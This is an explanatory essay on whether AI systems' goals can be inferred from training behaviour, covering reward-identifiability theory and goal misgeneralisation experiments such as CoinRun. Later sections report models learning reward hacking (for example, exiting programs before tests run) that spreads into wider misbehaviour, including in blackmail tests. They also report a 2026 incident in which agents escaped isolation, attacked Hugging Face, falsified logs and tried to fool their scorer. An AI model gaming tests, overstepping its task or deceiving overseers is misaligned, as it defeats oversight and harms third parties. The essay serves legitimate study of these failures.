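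Ben-David and colleagues constructed a case in which the inputs are similar but no shared rule exists. They placed points at equal distances along a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, which all have the answer "no", and the new inputs are the even-numbered points. The learner can choose only rules that cut the line once and answer "yes" on the left of the cut and "no" on the right. By the distance measure suited to such rules, the two sets are almost the same, because any stretch of the line holds about the same share of each. Yet they have no point in common, so the right answers on the even points could be all "no" or all "yes", and the training examples fit both. Covariate shift holds only trivially, because no input occurs in both settings.

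How much should this worry a developer? Ben-David and colleagues themselves remark that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, in people and animals as well as in machines. A theorem of this form establishes that a bad case exists for every method, not that bad cases are common. And where the two sufficient assumptions do hold, they give a useful limit. For any rule the learner can choose,

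|error in the new setting − error in training| ≤ λ + *d*

where *d* is the distance between the two sets of inputs and λ is the smallest combined error that any single available rule makes across the two settings. For a robot that can choose only between sorting by address and sorting by colour, λ is 0 if the company wants delivery by address, because the address rule is right everywhere. If a fraction *q* of the new parcels have misleading labels, *d* works out at 2*q*. The colour-sorting robot's error rate can therefore rise by at most 2*q*, and in fact it rises by *q*. With one misleading label in a hundred, the robot makes few extra errors even if it has the wrong goal. With misleading labels on most parcels, the bound is no help. The company also can't calculate λ without knowing the right answers in the new setting.

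An obvious remedy, giving extra weight in training to the old examples that most resemble the new inputs, can reduce errors or increase them. The impossibility paper describes two tasks that no learner could tell apart from the training data. On one, reweighting cuts the error rate from 100 per cent to nearly zero, and on the other it raises the error rate from zero to nearly 100 per cent. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these examples don't need answers, which makes them much easier to collect.

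The impossibility theorems would not apply to a learner that had a few examples with answers from the new setting. One correctly sorted parcel from the new supplier would show whether to sort by address or by colour. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010) studied how best to combine a small amount of such data with plentiful data from the old setting. Such examples again help only with situations that developers have already met.

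The theorems apply equally to a robot that skilfully sorts by colour and to one that drops the new supplier's parcels because they are slippery. They therefore give no reason to think goals are harder to predict than skills.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Research on inverse reinforcement learning deals with goals more directly, by inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the total reward. Later rewards count for less, because a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is slightly below 1.

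In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out methods for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. One intended use was to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. The main difficulty was that, for any given policy, many reward functions make it optimal. One of these gives zero reward for everything, so all policies do equally well. Ng and Russell proposed rules of thumb for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring a reward function under which the observed policy beats other policies by as much as possible.

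Much of this ambiguity turns out to be harmless. Consider a robot that carries a parcel from a conveyor belt, through a corridor, to bay A, where its task ends. It receives 1 for reaching the bay and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9. Now give each place *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* as follows:

*R′*(*s*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

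Let the corridor have a potential of 10 and the other two places 0. The rewards become:

| Move | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the belt | 0 | 0 |
| Belt to corridor | 0 | 9 |
| Wait in the corridor | 0 | −1 |
| Corridor back to belt | 0 | −10 |
| Corridor to bay A | 1 | −9 |

The best plan under the reshaped rewards is still to deliver the parcel at once, although the right-hand column alone might suggest that the robot seeks out corridors and avoids the bay. Direct delivery is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original rewards and 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 under the reshaped ones. A trip into the corridor and back to the belt is worth 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0, as before. Entering the corridor and waiting there forever is also worth 0, because the penalties of 1 per step add up to 9 after discounting and cancel the reward for entering.

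This works because each step adds the potential of the place it reaches and the next step subtracts it, so only −Φ(start) remains over a whole journey. The totals for all journeys from the same place shift by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of reshaping does not change the best policies in any environment of this type, so rebuilding the warehouse would not reveal a difference either. If a goal is the outcome that behaviour steers towards, the two columns describe the same goal.

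Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, made this idea exact. They treated each source of data as something computed from the true reward function, and each use of a learned reward function as something computed from the learned one. Ambiguity in the data is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result. They then worked out which changes to the reward function each source would fail to detect even with unlimited data. In most cases the remaining ambiguity does not matter to a developer who only wants the best policy for the environment that the data came from.

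They found that people's mistakes can help in learning a reward function. A popular method is to show people two stretches of behaviour and ask which is better. If people always choose correctly, their answers reveal only a ranking. If they make more mistakes when the two are close in value, and the mistakes follow a known formula, the frequency of mistakes also reveals how much better one stretch is than the other. Enough noisy answers about enough pairs can determine the reward of every step that is possible in the environment, which perfect answers can't always do. This result depends heavily on the formula being right, and real people's mistakes are unlikely to follow it exactly.

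Good performance in training is no longer reassuring once the environment changes. During training, a chute might drop a parcel into bay A half the time and back onto the belt the other half. For an agent that maximises expected reward, only the average of the two outcomes matters. If the average is 0.5, the bay could be worth 1 and the belt 0, or the bay 0 and the belt 1, or the bay 11 and the belt −10. The agent would make the same choices in training in all three cases. But once an engineer repairs the chute so that it always leads to the bay, using it is worth 1, 0 or 11. A new robot that maximised the inferred reward might use the chute whenever possible or never, depending on which values were inferred.

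Skalse and colleagues proved a general version. For any values assigned to the actions whose consequences have different probabilities in the new environment, some reward function gives those actions those values and still fits everything an observer could learn from the agent's choices in the old environment. The proof needs a reward that can depend on the situation a step leads to. If the reward depends only on the agent's current situation and its action, the values can no longer be chosen freely. People's comparisons of actual outcomes would also settle the case of the chute, because someone could say that a parcel in the bay is better than a parcel on the belt. Even then, the data would not determine the reward for any event that could not happen in training.

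Watching the agent in more environments can remove much of the ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) assumes an observer who can place the agent in any environment and see what it does. Setting aside superficial differences between reward functions, such as doubling every reward, the number of environments this observer needs grows only with log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is the tolerated error. If ε is 0.01, going from a thousand states to a million multiplies log(*d*/ε) by 1.6. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that when an agent's choices include a specified amount of randomness, an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments or under two different values of γ.

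These results are good news for a developer who can test a system widely. But they assume the observer knows how the agent turns its rewards into choices, whether it does so perfectly or with a particular kind of error.

### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They were thinking of machines that try to learn what people want, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They described an agent as a reward function *R* and a planner *p* that turns the reward function into a policy π, so *p*(*R*) = π. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. They also assumed that the observer knows π completely and can therefore predict every action the agent would take.

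Even this observer can't rule out any reward function, because for every *R* there is a planner that ignores *R* and always outputs π. Further observation doesn't help, since the observer has already observed all of π.

Suppose the parcel robot takes a blue-labelled parcel to bay B when it is addressed to bay A. The robot may aim to deliver by address but misread addresses printed next to blue ink. It may aim to sort by colour and make no mistakes. It may even aim to get every delivery wrong but be so bad at this that most parcels reach the right bay. The robot's behaviour is consistent with all three explanations, although the last is absurd.

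Most people would reject the absurd explanation by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this defence using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They considered three degenerate explanations:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π regardless.
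- The reward is 1 for whatever action π would take and 0 for any other, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is the negative of that one, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A programmer who already has π needs only a few more lines of code to write any of these degenerate forms. Every explanation yields π when its planner is run on its reward function, so the programmer can get π by running the shortest explanation and then put π into one of the degenerate forms. The result is only slightly longer than the shortest explanation, so simplicity gives little reason to reject it.

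The same reasoning applies to a complete reversal of preferences. If *p* and *R* explain an agent's behaviour, so do −*R* and a planner that flips the sign of its reward before doing what *p* did. The two sign changes cancel, so the behaviour is identical, and the program is about as long. An observer who chose the wrong pair would work to bring about what the agent most wants to avoid.

The last step of the argument is that an explanation of human behaviour that people would accept as sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but call it a conjecture. Their example is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation has to treat this as a bias, specify how strong it is, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from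 different cultures disagree about which choices are irrational, and even one person's judgement changes from one occasion to another. Any sensible explanation therefore contains decisions that the behaviour does not determine.

Critics of the conjecture argue that the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may work by containing that person's real preferences and ways of reasoning. Every degenerate explanation would then also have to contain them to generate π, so it could not be noticeably shorter than the true one. This remains possible, because nobody knows the most compact description of human behaviour. Critics also point out that Occam's razor works well enough in physics, even though one could insert two cancelling reversals into a physical theory. A defender can reply that physics has a natural division between laws and starting conditions, while nobody has found an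 equally natural one between preferences and errors.

The phrase "about as long" also allows a small difference in length, which could be decisive. A common way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's prior for each extra bit in its program, so an explanation that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less probable. The theorem does not determine which of the two opposite explanations is shorter. That can depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that no one has settled what counts as a reasonable language.

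People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. Such assumptions may work much less well for a trained network, which has no human upbringing or body.

The observer in the theorem predicts the agent perfectly and still doesn't know its preferences, so the theorem doesn't prove that nobody can predict what an AI system will do. The forum essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that one may attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences rather than to predict behaviour. A company that somehow knew its finished robot's whole policy, and only wanted to predict what the robot would do, could ignore the problem.

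Anyone who plans to improve a sorting robot needs to know whether it sorts by address or by colour. Suppose the robot took a blue-labelled parcel to the wrong bay, and its operator then fits a better camera. If the robot had been misreading addresses, the errors will stop. If it had been sorting by colour, it will now sort by colour more reliably. AI developers regularly replace their systems with more capable ones, and to predict the next version from the present one, they need to know which of the present version's failures were mistakes.

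### Why ordinary induction still works

Opponents of the pessimistic argument often reply that the same reasoning would undermine predictions everyone trusts. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, but they make conflicting predictions about emeralds first dug up after that date. Geologists still trust that those emeralds will be green. Opponents conclude that a likelihood ratio of 1 between two hypotheses about an AI system's goal shouldn't stop developers from trusting one of them either.

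The reply is right that a record never settles anything without a prior preference among hypotheses, and that people successfully rely on such preferences. There is still dispute over why a preference for simplicity should succeed. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued that learning theory doesn't justify it, because one could design equally efficient algorithms that favour the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, answer that his analysis omits features of the original algorithms that make such complexity-favouring versions impossible. But they defend the original algorithms as a practical basis for learning, not as a proof that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

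The reply works well against contrived hypotheses. The hypothesis that a robot will deliver by address until next March and then sort by colour is like the hypothesis that emeralds are grue. Unless the robot's training included something about dates, the company can give this hypothesis a tiny prior probability, which a likelihood ratio of 1 will leave unchanged.

Sorting by colour is a different kind of rival because it is not contrived. Detecting red takes far less machinery than reading an address, so a preference for simplicity may favour the goal that the company did not want. Goodman's puzzle doesn't help here, because the hypothesis that people trust about emeralds is also the simple one.

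Because the likelihood ratio is 1, a flawless record is also no evidence for the pessimists' view that the robot sorts by colour. Someone who is confident in that view needs a better reason than its consistency with the record. Either side could find a better reason by looking at what trained systems have done when a proxy and the intended goal called for different behaviour.

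## Experiments in which skill carried over and the goal did not

CoinRun is a simple video game for training AI agents that generates a new level each time. An agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where the coin could lie anywhere within reach.

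The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. In training, "reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score, much as sorting by address and sorting by colour had for the parcel robot, and the agents had learned something closer to "go right". Pessimists had argued for years that this could happen, and this study, which first circulated in 2021, gave the first experimental demonstrations.

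Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at a random spot in a different share of the training levels each time. With a share of just 2 per cent, agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the misses further. As with the parcels, a few conflicting cases helped a lot, but the researchers knew which feature to vary.

The original agents had not completely ignored the coin, either. An agent that couldn't see the coin would still hit it sometimes by chance, so the researchers worked out how often such an agent would miss it. Even agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed it less often than that.

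Variety helped less in a second game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, using progressively larger regions. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because location was an imperfect guide even in training. Perhaps the agents kept relying on location because doing so reduced their reward only slightly.

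In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This counts as a failure only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which retells the coin experiment, describes such cases as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data. Ngo objects to this kind of wording.

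In the last game, an agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

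### A guide that leads the wrong way

These were small networks playing arcade games, and the experimenters had arranged the training so that a proxy would be available. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company DeepMind, added a case in which nobody had designed the training to produce the failure. An agent moved around a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It earned points for each correct visit and lost points for each wrong one. It didn't know the order at the start, but during training it often had a partner, a simple program that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

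Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing points, even though it could observe its recent rewards. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This capability failure lost far fewer points than skilfully following the anti-expert did.

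The agent got no reward for following its partner, but the training did push it to predict where the partner was. This makes the result less surprising, since learning to predict the partner's position may have made it unusually easy to steer by.

The second example used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights that DeepMind announced in 2021. The researchers showed it ten worked dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns, in which a user asks for the value of an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6 and the computer asks for each unknown before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although its instructions told it to give the value once all the variables were known. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering. No weights changed,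 so the "training" was only the ten dialogues, and a wider choice of examples might well have prevented the mistake.

Shah and colleagues define capability and goal in terms that apply to any learning system, so that they can decide which failures count as goal misgeneralisation. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if it could quickly learn to do the task well there, for instance after a better prompt or a little extra training. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without that help. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

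Langosco and colleagues had used a different test, based on whether a path looks more like that of an agent heading for some target or of a mechanism following an arbitrary rule. They calculated both probabilities for paths through a small grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that reliably went to where its target used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and then got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds, and it needs a prior over possible goals that nobody knows how to choose. The DeepMind definition avoids both problems, but whoever applies it must judge what counts as "quickly" and "well".

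Developers cannot use either paper to estimate how often such failures will occur. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, and they asked for more systematic work. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to that. It tests agents from more than 100 different training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to find out whether knowing the pipeline is enough to predict what an agent will pursue. The paper reports that its prediction method fits the data well.

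### Does the skill survive?

Sceptics can object that the experimenters made it too easy for skill to carry over. They moved a coin and left the rest of the game unchanged, so the agents could still jump. In the real world, a change large enough to separate a proxy from the intended goal may also damage the skills that would make pursuing the proxy dangerous. Skill did fail in the tumour detectors, whose accuracy fell to chance at a new hospital, and in the agent whose view was turned upside down.

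Experimenters can check whether an agent kept its skill by scoring it on the proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this for several games, using a proxy score that was not used in training. In its version of keys and chests, an agent could reach at most three chests in the levels that separated the two goals, so an agent that carried more than three keys was probably collecting keys for their own sake. Trends in the proxy measures mirrored those in the true score, which suggests that the failing agents kept enough skill to pursue the proxy.

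The objection still has some force, because wrong goals and lost skill can occur together. When Langosco's agent tried to pick up the pictures of keys, it pursued the wrong goal incompetently. How often the two occur together outside games is unknown, and these experiments can't show it.

If losing skill limits the harm from a wrong goal, restoring the skill removes that protection. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain this with an agent that plans using two learned models. The first, *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁), predicts the next situation from the present one and an action. The second, *p*(*r*ₜ | *s*ₜ), predicts the reward in each situation. To choose an action, the agent uses the first model to predict where various plans would lead and the second to score them. Improving the first model should reduce capability failures,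 but if the second is biased towards the wrong outcomes, the improvement lets the agent plan more competently for those outcomes.

Suppose the agent reaches whatever it aims for with probability *q*, and otherwise gets stuck and does neither good nor harm. If reaching the target is worth *v* to the designers, their expected value is *q* × *v*. Engineering work that improves predictions might raise *q* from 0.5 to 0.9. This would raise the designers' expected gain from 5 to 9 if *v* = 10, but would raise their expected loss from 5 to 9 if *v* = −10.

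The argument depends on the two models being separate, so that one can improve without the other changing. Many networks aren't divided this way, and in those a better understanding of the world might also improve the goal, though this isn't guaranteed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent which performs well across enough changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works. The proof takes the agent's goal as given, so it doesn't show that an agent with accurate knowledge of the world has the goal its designers wanted.

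### Equal scores, different rules

In the coin and maze experiments, agents trained from different random starting points failed in the same way, but with some language classifiers, chance made a large difference. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer and in the order of the training examples. On an ordinary test, they scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

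The researchers then tested whether the copies relied on a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from zero to 66.2 per cent. Their scores on the ordinary test did not show which copies would do badly.

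D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in several other fields, including medical imaging, and called it underspecification. They retrained models, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models did about equally well on standard tests but differed on tests for particular weaknesses. Langosco and colleagues regard the coin and the cheese as examples of the same problem, in which the outcome depends on the training method's inductive bias.

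A classifier doesn't steer towards any outcome in the world, so these results concern rules rather than goals. It is also hard to tell whether a classifier that fails has lost a skill or is skilfully applying the wrong rule, although a score of zero, well below chance, looks like the consistent use of a wrong rule. The results still matter for prediction, because if luck can decide which rule a network learns, even someone who knew everything about the data and the method could sometimes give only the odds of its learning each rule.

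### One trick, several framings

With language models, researchers can also keep the learned behaviour the same and change only the words around it. The behaviour is usually reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with exploitable tests, and the models learned to cheat. The models then also behaved badly in situations unrelated to programming tests, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When the training prompt presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

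In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct programs would fail. The prompt included hints about two tricks, one of which was to make the program exit before any test ran. In some runs, it also included a statement that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case.

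The researchers then measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from staged conversations with an AI auditor. The other two measured how often the model misbehaved in a scenario that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, and how often it framed a colleague for a financial offence. Five runs without the permissive wording ended with average scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with that wording scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

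For a third framing, the researchers trained the model, before the training on programming problems, on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when the researchers argued against it. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than those of any model trained without the documents or the permissive prompt. Part of the increase came before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone made it do worse in the blackmail scenario, but the difference remained when the researchers left that scenario out. Someone who predicted the effect of the training from this model's stated opinion of reward hacking would have got the direction wrong.

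Jose and Stastny report that Golechha, Black and Bloom found no measurable benefit from the permissive prompt in the models they tested. Researchers also disagree about why the prompt helps when it does. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Riché and Warncke attribute part of the effect to the presence of a fixed prompt in training. The model may learn to cheat only when it sees that prompt, whatever the prompt says.

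*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. Two small models cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time when the prompt included a hint about the loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed the hint. But the wording seems to matter too. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model entirely on examples of cheating and found that four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well than instructions that encouraged it.

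The tests in these experiments wrongly rewarded cheating, whereas Langosco's reward in the coin and maze experiments was correct but did not settle what the agent should aim for. Reward hacking is therefore not goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense. But the models did generalise from their training to other situations, and their behaviour there varied even though they had learned to pass the same tests by the same tricks. This supports the pessimists' claim that a training score does not determine later behaviour. It also gives developers an easy way to influence that behaviour. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic has disclosed in its risk reports that it used inoculation prompting when it trained two of its models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6.

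### Inferring a motive after an attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which it must use one specified software weakness to retrieve a secret string of text. Many tasks were impossible because the specified weakness did not give access to the string. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. These agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

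There were two obvious explanations for the attack. The agents might have wanted to steal solutions, or they might have wanted to learn how the program that scored them worked, so that they could fool it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the second motive seemed to be the main one. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the text in which the models reason before they act, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They used AI agents to label the apparent reasons of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, and an attacker could have several:

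| Apparent reason for joining | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts can't show which motive came first, because at least 86 of the 100 attackers must have had both of the top two labels. The rest of the record supports METR's conclusion better. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution and had worked out how to produce the right string without one. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong method. Knowing more about the scorer might have solved that problem, but a stolen answer would not have. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so submitting the string would have been enough.

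METR acknowledged that this reading is uncertain. It did not have time to inspect the labels carefully. The labelling agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors elsewhere in the investigation and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5 per cent of the attackers also ran on Sol, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in some of its analysis. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified, although the falsifications METR found were all small and obvious tests.

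Even if the labels are right, "get a passing score" doesn't describe everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, to gather information for the others. One reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own chance of success was probably already near zero. A researcher pointed out that the agents had sometimes been trained to collaborate, which might explain why they took on work that other agents gave them. They may have acted from several dispositions that happened to favor the same actions for a few days.

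The agents were highly skilled at something their developers did not want, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. If training had rewarded unnoticed cheating, the agents were doing more of what had earned them rewards, and the fault lay in the scoring. If training had rewarded only honest solutions, the attack would be a much larger version of the coin experiment.

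### Behaviour and inner goals

In CoinRun, the agent's behaviour on the test levels fitted both "go right" and "go to the wall at the end". To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. METR could not run a similar test to separate the two suspected motives of the model behind about 95 per cent of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident.

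They also examined the "critic", the part of the trained system that estimates how much reward is still to come. In training, these estimates guide the "actor", which chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. The actor and the critic had learned from the same rewards but had picked up different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

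Critics object that such experiments show only behaviour. Saying that an agent "has the goal" of going right may only summarise the fact that it goes right. Neither research group claims much more. Shah and colleagues state that their definition doesn't require a model to represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it. Ngo and colleagues use a stricter notion, under which a system plans towards an internally represented goal only if it consistently chooses its actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain outcomes. The CoinRun agent might meet that standard, or it might only combine a habit of moving right with skill at jumping.

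The objection is correct about what the experiments show, but a summary of behaviour can still be useful if it holds in new situations. "Go right" gave the correct prediction for a wall that the agent had never been able to pass through, while "go to the wall" gave the wrong one. A goal defined by behaviour has to support predictions of this kind, as "go right" does here.

The summary is less useful for predicting behavior under much larger changes or in a more capable system. An agent that predicts outcomes could find a new route to the right-hand end, perhaps one its designers would hate, while an agent acting from habit would stop where the habit no longer worked. The games don't show which kind of agent the researchers have trained, which is one reason some of them later looked inside a maze-running network.

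## What high competence implies about motivation

A system that acts only from habit, as the CoinRun agent may have done, fails when something unexpected gets in its way. A system that keeps succeeding at long tasks full of unexpected events probably has more than habits, so its competence is evidence about its motivation. Alignment researchers have built several arguments on this idea, and some establish much more than others.

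### Steering past obstacles

Nate Soares gave the idea its best-known form in a 2023 forum post, *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He observed that AI systems were bad at long-horizon tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. He claimed these were more or less the same fact. Plans for the real world keep going wrong, so a system can reliably complete such a project only if it notices each setback, finds a way round it and keeps pursuing the same target. Soares says that such a system "wants" the outcome "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that it has a goal, whether or not it has feelings. Borrowing an example from Yudkowsky, he wrote that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but that people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

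Suppose a project runs into 50 independent obstacles, and a system gets back on course after each one with probability 0.95. It will finish only about 8 per cent of such projects. To finish 90 per cent, it has to get back on course 99.8 per cent of the time. A high success rate on long tasks therefore shows that a system rarely fails to get back on course after an obstacle.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* provides a little direct evidence. It reports a correlation of 0.95 between agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, and their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The result is preliminary, and generally more capable agents would tend to do well on both tests anyway.

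A system steers towards an outcome only as far as it can handle the obstacles in the way. A chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, and Soares counts this as a limited kind of wanting. One critic replied that the program would not try to stop someone who flipped the board over. Both are right. The program's wins are evidence that it can overcome an opponent's moves, which were the only obstacles it met.

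Soares's second claim, for which he admitted giving even less argument, is that the target a system needs to do well on long tasks need not be the one its developers trained it on or asked for. Early humans behaved as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The invention of birth control showed that people had been pursuing good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which had correlated with having descendants. Soares expects AI to have a similar tangle of aims that correlated with the intended one during training. So his argument, if it succeeds, shows that a very competent system steers towards something, but it doesn't show what the system steers towards.

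Christiano agreed that more powerful systems would be more likely to want things in this sense, but he thought Soares had overstated the connection. Suppose a language model proposes good strategies for getting X whenever someone asks it to, and adapts them as obstacles arise. It wants X by Soares's definition, but its user can change what it wants by typing a different request. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. Christiano thought Soares's case was persuasive mostly because it switched between that sense of "want" and the one Soares had defined.

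Soares had answered a similar objection before. He argued that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance, because the plan would have to cover every possible result of every experiment along the way. Critics replied that nobody needs a full plan, because a person or a very simple program can query the model for the best next action after each surprise. The model then only responds to queries, and the target belongs to the person or program sending them.

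A more sympathetic commenter suggested looking at the model and the program together, since the two may steer persistently towards an outcome even if the model alone has no goals. That seems right, and it is partly reassuring, because people can read a target typed into a program. But the same commenter expected developers to hand more and more of the steering to the model, because a system that handles its own setbacks is more efficient. Reading the target also helps only if the model answers the question it was asked.

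### Bundles of habits

A system might complete a long task without any single lasting goal. Another commenter on Soares's post compared many human wants to a business in a well-run economy. An apple-pie business forms when pies are profitable and dissolves when they aren't, and nobody fights to keep making pies. Someone replied that the owner still wants money and status, which are lasting wants. They disagree about whether a capable mind must contain anything like an owner, or could instead be a bundle of habits and short-lived aims that happen to work well together.

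Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for evidence in the way models fail. A model that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way every time, while a bundle of habits might go wrong differently on each attempt. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and the variance is how widely separate attempts scatter around that average. The researchers call the variance divided by the total error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, where every mistake is consistent, to 1, where every mistake is inconsistent.

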